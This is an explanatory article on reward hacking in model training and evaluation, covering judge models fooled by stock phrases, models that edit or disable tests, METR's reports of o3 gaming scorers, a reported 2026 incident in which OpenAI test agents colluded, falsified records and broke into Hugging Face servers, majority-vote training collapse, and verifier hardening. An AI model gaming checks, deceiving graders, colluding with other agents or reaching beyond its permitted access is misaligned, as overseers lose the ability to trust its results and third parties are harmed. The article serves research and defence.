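When answers are hard for a program to compare, developers often use a language model as the verifier, but text that isn't an answer can sometimes fool it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues gave judging models single punctuation marks and stock phrases that introduce reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these non-answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All four models date from 2024, so newer judges may do better, but Zhao and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably safer.

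Training alone can lead a policy to exploit this weakness. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the outputs became the same stock phrase. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model ten times against a pass/fail judge on mathematics problems. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, and the pattern was established within about 170 steps. The other five didn't collapse, so a single successful run would have been poor evidence that the judge was safe.

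In 2025, Huang and colleagues compared model judges with rule-based programs. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that the rule-based programs accepted were correct, but the programs missed 7% to 14% of the correct answers. On general science questions, where people can phrase an answer in many ways, the programs missed 42% to 65%. Simple patterns fooled model judges in up to 77.9% of cases when the judges wrote out their verdict as text, but judges that only output a score resisted the same patterns.

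The two kinds of mistake affected training differently, as one would expect from the experiments with planted errors. The rule-based program's mistaken rejections lowered the model's final accuracy. With a judge that wrote out its verdicts, the reward rose after about step 450 while real accuracy fell.

### Models that can edit the test

If a model can edit the files that contain the tests, it can change the tests instead of solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small task in which the model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle, another holds the test, and the model can rewrite both. It earns 1 if the test passes, along with a basic reward for correct formatting. The researchers kept their own copy of each puzzle, so they could tell which passing answers solved the original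 puzzle.

Of eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although cheating would have earned them the same reward.

The researchers then repeated the training on those six models after a common preparatory step, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as developers often do, kept every one that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept had passed by cheating. After this step, two of the six models ended up cheating in most of their attempts, with peaks of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

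When the researchers removed the cheating examples, of which there were fewer than 200, and retrained one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. So those examples had led to the cheating in that model. They had entered the data because the researchers used the pass/fail test to choose the examples as well as to reward the model later.

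The examples also affected how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without examples, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Some of this behaviour carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three of the tests visible. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that relied on tricks such as copying the expected outputs into the program rose from 4% before training to 41% after. A language model judged which solutions relied on tricks, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

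### Giving up on cheating and returning to it

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models permission to rewrite the tests for programming problems, but never suggested that they do so. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In all five repeats with each model, training went through the same three stages:

- In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their new tests still checked something, and their own programs failed them.
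- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, because the problems were hard for models of this size.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that checked nothing.

By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of its attempts, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 did so in 78.9%. When it could no longer edit the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of new problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without that ability.

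Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to cheating because honest attempts earned too little. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. The researchers also limited how many correct programs could count in each training step. The lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This is good evidence that scarce honest rewards speed up the return to cheating, but it doesn't establish their further suggestion that the honest attempts taught the models how to cheat better.

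In both projects, the researchers deliberately left the tests editable. Wu and Tang point out that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than their method of discouraging shortcuts, which reduces the reward for attempts whose internal activity resembles taking one. The experiments show how models behave when they can edit the tests, but not how often developers let them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

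A model can also pick up an exploit from another model's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) prepared four openly available models with documents about how test software works, then trained them on hard programming problems. All four learned to make the test software report passes for programs that didn't work. When the instructions described and prohibited the exploits, cheating started later and was less common, but still happened.

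The researchers then gave passing programs from two of these models to other AI systems as reference material for different problems. When shown ten programs from one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed exploit in 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%, all without further training. A team of agents that shares passing programs can therefore spread exploits along with good solutions, although models differ greatly in how often they use them.

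### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell from a passing program whether the model cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. For instance, the task might be to write a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the program to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore violated the instructions.

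GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected test result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, behaved differently each time they ran, or made every comparison return equal. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all of these methods. Making the test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary problems.

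Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the shorter problems than on the SWE-bench tasks. On the shorter problems, when tests contradicted each other, it cheated more than 85% of the time under two loosely worded prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest. One of the loose prompts told the model both to follow the written task and to pass all the tests, so a model that passed was following half of a contradictory request. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

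Letting the model end the task by asking for a person to step in had a larger effect there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A plain pass/fail score gives no credit for reporting a broken test, just as it gives none for "I don't know".

### Cheating by leading models in ordinary tests

Models also cheat on tasks that nobody designed to tempt them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did so when METR tested it on programming and AI research tasks. When asked to write a very fast program, o3 submitted one that looked up the correct answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time. On one of the research tasks, o3 cheated in every one of METR's runs.

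Earlier examples of reward hacking, such as the boat going round in circles, involved systems that had no information about what their designers intended. That lack of information explains o3's behavior less well. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably defended what it had done.

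Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect in the task METR used to test this. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute that studies AI risks, gives a cheating rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use methods the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could easily be chance, but there was no sign of the large fall one would hope for.

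People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR also says that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and that on rare occasions they used them.

o3 earned no training reward for its scores in these tests. METR treats the cheating as a habit that probably came from training on similar tasks, where cheating had paid. This is plausible, especially given the training experiments on smaller models, but tests of a finished model can't confirm it.

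### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could have exploited the specified weakness.

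OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces its background to May. In a training run, an agent needed files from the internet but had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

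The agents in the July test were also supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything.

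OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, which was an indirect sign of success. As METR understands it, the agents could have passed by simply submitting their flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a model would also read the record of their actions to see whether they had used the specified weakness. They therefore looked for ways to make it seem that they had obtained a flag legitimately. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to falsify the records or interfere with the grading.

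About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, which they hoped to do by finding records of other ExploitGym runs there. They seem to have cared less about finding proper solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks had none. OpenAI's account instead emphasizes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. Both motives may have been present among so many agents. METR based its conclusion on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but it had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

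OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. This did not give them a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined, which ended on 13 July. However, they developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. METR found such falsified entries in at least 96 of the records, all apparently small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about the falsification was always about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

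When these agents expected a stricter check, they turned to the evidence they thought it would use instead of returning to the intended task, which many of them couldn't have done anyway.

It is hard to know how far this generalises. The agents' assignment was to break into software, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of it. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

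### Will stronger agents undermine their evaluations?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent as a worker with limited effort and prove that it will neglect the aspects of quality that a fixed evaluation doesn't measure. They also conjecture, explicitly without proof, that more capable agents will move from gaming within an evaluation to making the evaluation itself less effective.

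An agent can gain from making its output harder to assess because honest work has diminishing returns. Suppose an agent earns a score of 2√*e* for *e* hours of work, so an extra hour adds about 1/√*e*, while each hour spent obscuring the result adds 0.2. After 25 hours of work, another hour adds less than 0.2. An agent with a budget of 20 hours will therefore spend all of it on work, while one with 100 hours will spend 25 on work and 75 on obscuring the result. The person relying on the evaluation could be worse off with a more capable agent, which is Wang and Huang's second conjecture.

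These invented numbers give a sharp threshold because the first hour of obscuring is worth only 0.2. If a little obscuring were extremely valuable, even a weak agent would do some, and there would be no threshold. If obscuring were worth nothing, no agent would do it. Whether a threshold exists therefore depends on the returns to obscuring, which nobody has measured.

The July incident doesn't confirm the conjecture, because the agents tried to tamper with the records and the grading. Wang and Huang define the shift as producing outputs that an evaluator can't assess accurately, and they expressly exclude altering the evaluator's code.

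The other studies also show no simple trend with capability. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the ImpossibleBench tests and often cheated the most, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the train puzzles, GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the smaller models in its family. Stronger models can find more exploits, but they need them less often, and developers may have trained them differently.

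### Whether pass/fail scoring causes the cheating

In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks, many of them pass/fail. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where better results earn higher scores. This might suggest that pass/fail scores discourage cheating.

But the two collections differ in other ways. METR notes that o3 could see the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to that possibility. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked with different supporting software. METR could start looking for cheating on RE-Bench by checking suspiciously high scores, but a pass/fail score is never suspiciously high, so on HCAST it relied on another model to flag runs. Some of the difference could therefore be due to unnoticed cheating on HCAST.

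Graded rewards can be gamed. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the reward came from a model that scores each step of an argument. When researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, which means that much of the improvement had been in style. MIRI recounts a case in which an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, which also came to mention creatures excessively.

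A model that can rewrite the check can give itself full marks on any scale, so the number of possible scores makes little difference at that point. But a pass/fail reward might make the model more likely to try rewriting the check. Wu and Tang's models turned to cheating sooner when honest rewards were made scarcer. Pass/fail rewards make honest rewards scarce on hard problems because they give nothing for partial progress, so giving credit for each test passed could delay the cheating. Wu and Tang didn't test that, and their reward wasn't purely pass/fail, since it gave 0.5 to programs that only compiled.

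Khalifa and colleagues tried adding a middle value, giving Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the run, when it passed after tampering with a file. Cheating stayed below 20%, with the lowest rewards working best, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. But the middle value was useful only because the researchers could detect the tampering. With the same detector, they could have scored those attempts 0 and kept the reward pass/fail.

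## Majority votes used to decide what passes

A vote can decide a pass/fail verdict. For example, a developer might show each answer to three language models and pass it if at least two judge it correct. This is majority rule between two options, so a judge can never help an answer fail by voting "pass".

But that guarantee covers only the judges. The system being judged has no vote, and it is the one that gains from gaming, by submitting wrong answers that the judges accept. If a stock phrase convinces two of the three judges that an empty answer is correct, both vote honestly and the answer passes.

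### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for a panel is that several judges are more accurate than one. It goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%. The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate if each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three judges and only about 2% of the time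 with 101.

Correlated errors reduce the gain or remove it. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 80% of the time, like each of its members. Suppose instead that every judge gets the same 10% of answers wrong, and that on the rest each judge is independently right eight times in nine. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and no panel of such judges, however large, can exceed 90%. Training a policy against this panel could lower the panel's accuracy further, because the policy could learn to produce more of the answers that every judge gets wrong.

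### What a panel of AI judges is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as the correct one.

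The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges *k* and this correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.18.$$

At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

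The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently, it was right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A developer would need some correct answers to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

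People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found almost the same figure, 1.99 votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses to questions with fixed correct answers. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem either. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers.

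*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten openly available judges was worth 3.51 independent votes. A panel can still be useful when this number is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any one of them. Adding a model from a new family helped that panel more than adding a new prompt.

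### Judges with a shared goal and private evidence

The jury theorem assumes that judges vote according to their own evidence. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that voting this way isn't always best for the judges, even if there are only two options and they all want the same result.

For example, suppose three reviewers decide by majority whether to pass a program, and half of all programs are correct. Each reviewer runs separate tests and votes without sharing the results. A reviewer's tests come back clean 90% of the time for a correct program and 40% of the time for a faulty one. All three reviewers want to pass correct programs and fail faulty ones.

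Eva, one of the reviewers, gets a clean result. On that evidence alone, the program is 69% likely to be correct. But her vote changes the verdict only if the other two disagree. If they vote honestly, this means one of them found a problem. The probability that two particular reviewers get a clean result and the third finds a problem is 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for a correct program and 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.096 for a faulty one. So whenever Eva's vote matters, the program is more likely to be faulty, and she should vote "fail" despite her clean result. If she always votes "fail", the panel's accuracy rises from 81% to 82.5%.

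Majority rule doesn't suit the evidence here. A clean result is fairly weak evidence that a program works, since many faulty programs produce one, while a problem is strong evidence that it doesn't. If the panel passed a program only when all three reviewers voted for it, each reviewer would do best to vote honestly, and the panel would be right about 83% of the time.

In other cases, honest voting fails because the rule requires unanimity. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Suppose twelve jurors each have independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, half of all defendants are guilty, and the jurors want to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. A conviction needs all twelve votes, so a juror whose evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those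 eleven are voting honestly, their evidence all points to guilt, and the odds of guilt are about a million to one even after counting the juror's own evidence. The juror should therefore vote to convict.

But if every juror always voted to convict, the votes would carry no information, and each juror would do better to follow the evidence. The two considerations balance when jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 81% of the time. The jury then convicts 13.9% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. A jury of three would convict fewer innocent defendants, 7.9%. If seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict, no juror could do better than voting honestly, and the jury would convict 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquit 1.9% of guilty ones. The model leaves out deliberation, when real jurors can share their evidence before voting.

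This is consistent with the proof for two-option votes, which covers voters like Ana, who know which option they prefer. Eva doesn't know which verdict she prefers, because that depends on whether the program is correct, and the other votes are evidence about that. When she votes "fail" against her own evidence, she is still voting for the verdict she would want in the only situation where her vote decides the result.

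AI judges would have to know about the panel and its voting rule to reason this way. Kohli's prompt for the sentence pairs mentioned neither, so shared errors are the more immediate concern for panels like that one.

### Training on a model's own majority answer

Developers can also hold a vote among a model's own answers. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model on questions for which nobody has supplied the correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the answer key. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. (With more than two different answers, this "majority" may be only a plurality.)

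When a majority vote decides what passes, the system being judged is also a voter, and votes on the winning side are rewarded. The two-option guarantee doesn't cover people who are paid for agreeing with the majority, because they have a reason to vote as they expect others to, regardless of their own view. Training with this reward pushes a model's answers towards agreement in much the same way.

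The method can work well at first. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. They warn that this model may already have been trained on the problems. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can do better than the majority vote that supplied its rewards.

At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers often differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model's eight attempts give 7 twice and six other wrong numbers once each. The majority answer, 7, is wrong, but six of the eight attempts still correctly get a reward of 0.

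Much of the gain comes from making the model more consistent. Suppose that on one question it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. On another, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If training on majority votes makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%. But the model can no longer solve the second question, which it previously had a 94% chance of solving at least once in eight attempts.

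Results from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, fit this pattern. They applied majority-vote training to three models at test time. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with four to sixteen attempts per problem:

| Model | Correct on a single attempt, before | After | Correct at least once in several attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
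| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3% | 38.0% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.6% | 33.2% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 46.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |

(The paper describes Llama's single-attempt accuracy as falling from 36.92% to 35.09%, but those figures average both kinds of score.) *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this loss of correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

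### How agreement replaces correctness

An ordinary verifier accepts the same answer throughout training, whereas a majority reward accepts whatever answer the model already gives most often. Rewarding that answer makes it more common still. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy converges on the initial majority answer, right or wrong, provided that each update makes that answer more likely and it stays in the majority. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. Among 1,792 decided questions in runs of 300 steps, no other answer overtook the one that had reached 95%.

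Sampling more answers doesn't help if the most common one is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for questions with two possible answers, the jury theorem then works in reverse, and a larger sample makes a wrong majority more likely.

A second problem on large sets of questions is that a model can get full marks on every question, including those it can't solve, by always giving the same answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems. At first, the model's accuracy on other problems rose about as fast as when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the level eventually reached by training with correct answers. Then the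 reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. The model wrote nearly random text, followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

A model's reasoning can stay correct even when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It got the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

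Ye and colleagues explain why one answer can take over across all questions. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. The answer then wins more votes, which leads to more updates in its favour. In their longer runs, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Gupta and Joshi report that in one collapse in that work, the accuracy of the model's attempts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

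Careful tuning seems to delay the collapse but not prevent it. He et al. adjusted the batch size, the drift penalty, the number of attempts and the randomness of sampling. Even when they combined the most stable settings, their model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Training on a small set of questions is safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on a test of only 30 problems, its attempts at almost every problem soon agreed with each other, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model ran out of disagreements to learn from before it could learn to give every problem the same answer.

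### What a little outside checking adds

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their training problems, with correct answers, and used them to detect when accuracy peaked. The model at that point was also close to its best on the other tests. They also tried taking all the majority answers from the original model before training began. This kept training stable because the model could no longer change the answer key by changing its own answers. The results were similar to the best from the usual method.

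*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal proof to check only the most common answer to each problem. The model answers each problem eight times. Other software then translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and tries to prove that the answer is correct. If it succeeds, the attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1. If it fails, they get a small penalty, and among the remaining answers, the more common ones get higher rewards.

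Ye and colleagues tried a remedy without any outside check. They still based the reward on how common an answer was, but they used it to adjust only the model's reasoning and not the final answer itself. The two projects used the same three models and the same nine benchmarks, so we can compare their average scores:

| Model | Before training | Majority reward | Ye and colleagues' method | Lean check | Correct answers as rewards |
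|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Training with the Lean check did about as well on average as training on correct answers, but results varied by test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8% with the Lean check and 18.3% with correct answers. The model trained with the Lean check made up for this by doing better on other tests, mainly one of general knowledge. Because the translation into Lean can go wrong, only 84.5% of the answers that the check accepted were correct, though this was higher than the 75.9% for a language model acting as judge.

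Chen, Fu and colleagues also tested what happens if the majority answer still earns the reward when the proof fails. The average scores fell to 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2, below those for the plain majority reward. They conclude that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up the collapse. But the majority answer then earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, just as in a plain majority vote, so the proof check can't explain the difference. The difference may come from when the scores were measured. Ye and colleagues report the same majority-vote scores and say that they used the best point in training for methods that later collapsed. If that explains the difference, the plain majority scores in the table are higher than they would be at the end of a long run.

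Ye and colleagues' method came within a point of the Lean check on all three models, so outside checking isn't the only way to avoid an early collapse. However, their reward still favours a wrong answer if it is the most common one, whereas the Lean check gives that answer no reward if its proof fails.

How developers use limited outside information also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, only 25% to 39% of the answers that an automated checker endorsed were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still improved on plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same checker to discard answers made the results worse.

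## Making the check harder to exploit

A model in training can find a verifier's mistakes by trial and error, so developers have good reason to look for them first. Software engineers do this kind of search by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles.

### Attacking the verifier before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) put realistic bugs in each of three small verifiers and then fuzzed them. The verifiers checked arithmetic answers, short programs and commands written in JSON, a common data format. The arithmetic verifier took the first number in a response as the answer, so a response could contain the right number, end with a wrong one and still pass.

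Ray generated altered answers and gave each one to both the buggy verifier and a stricter version. Any answer that only the buggy verifier accepted showed a flaw to fix. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none, which is unsurprising because Ray designed them with the same list of bugs in mind. It is more useful to know which fixes helped most. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong arithmetic answers accepted from 83% to 23%. For programs, refusing to count printed text as a correct result cut the share from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

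A low error rate can also mislead. When Ray tried jsonschema, an existing tool for checking JSON, it accepted none of 80 wrong commands. But it couldn't read any of them, so the test didn't show whether it would reject a wrong command it could read.

For larger programs, the attacker can be a language model. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The model saw the problem, the relevant tests and the beginning of the project's own fix, which it had to avoid copying. Rajan ran each passing fix alongside the project's fix and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. Of the 49 tasks, 11 (22.4%) were exploitable. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were exploitable over three runs.

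The first version of Rajan's paper gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4, which appears to be the source of the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi report. The 28.6% was too high because on three tasks, the only "wrong" fixes that passed were really the correct one. The newer figures may still be too high, since a fix can differ from the project's own and still be good. For Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks had a problem description that mentioned the case where the two fixes behaved differently. A model in training also wouldn't normally see the correct fix, and when Sonnet 5.5 didn't see it, its rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

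Attackers miss some flaws that simpler methods find. Rajan also tested programs that grade scientific results. An AI agent told to exploit these graders failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took correct results for 40 tasks and corrupted them, such as by rescaling or shuffling the numbers. Five of the graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table with its other key figures missing.

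### Repairing the tests without breaking them

A repaired test has to reject the exploit and still accept correct work, and language models are poor at writing such tests. When Rajan had Sonnet 4 write some, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the project's own fix. In another run, a language model acting as judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but Rajan ran the tests and could confirm only one repair. The first version of the paper relied on such a judge for its figure of nine repairs out of eleven.

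It works much better to keep a new test only if it accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong one when someone actually runs it. Rajan applied this rule to the data behind an open coding model and obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that had passed the original tests. (Language models decided which fixes were wrong, with no human review.)

A test can meet this standard and still reject a good solution that differs from the reference. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) therefore uses three AI agents. The hacker looks for exploits, the fixer changes the verifier to block them, and the solver attempts the task honestly. A change is kept only if the solver still passes. In an experiment that checked changes against a reference solution instead, the fixer blocked a legitimate programming function along with the exploits. The error went undetected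 because the reference solution didn't use that function.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop and also requires each repaired verifier to accept a collection of legitimate solutions. According to Rajan, this method cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Stronger tests can change the apparent ranking of AI systems. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing solutions from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

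Thorough repairs can still leave many tasks exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23. In one, a security option that should have rejected all untrusted arguments rejected only the two used in the tests.

Developers can repair a language-model judge by training it to reject the phrases that fooled it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of errors accepted in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses that the original judge had allowed. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

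### Limiting what a model can reach

Some exploits depend on access to files that the model doesn't need. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 AI models on long tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a folder belonging to the grading software and copied them. When the folder was removed, o3 searched the log instead.

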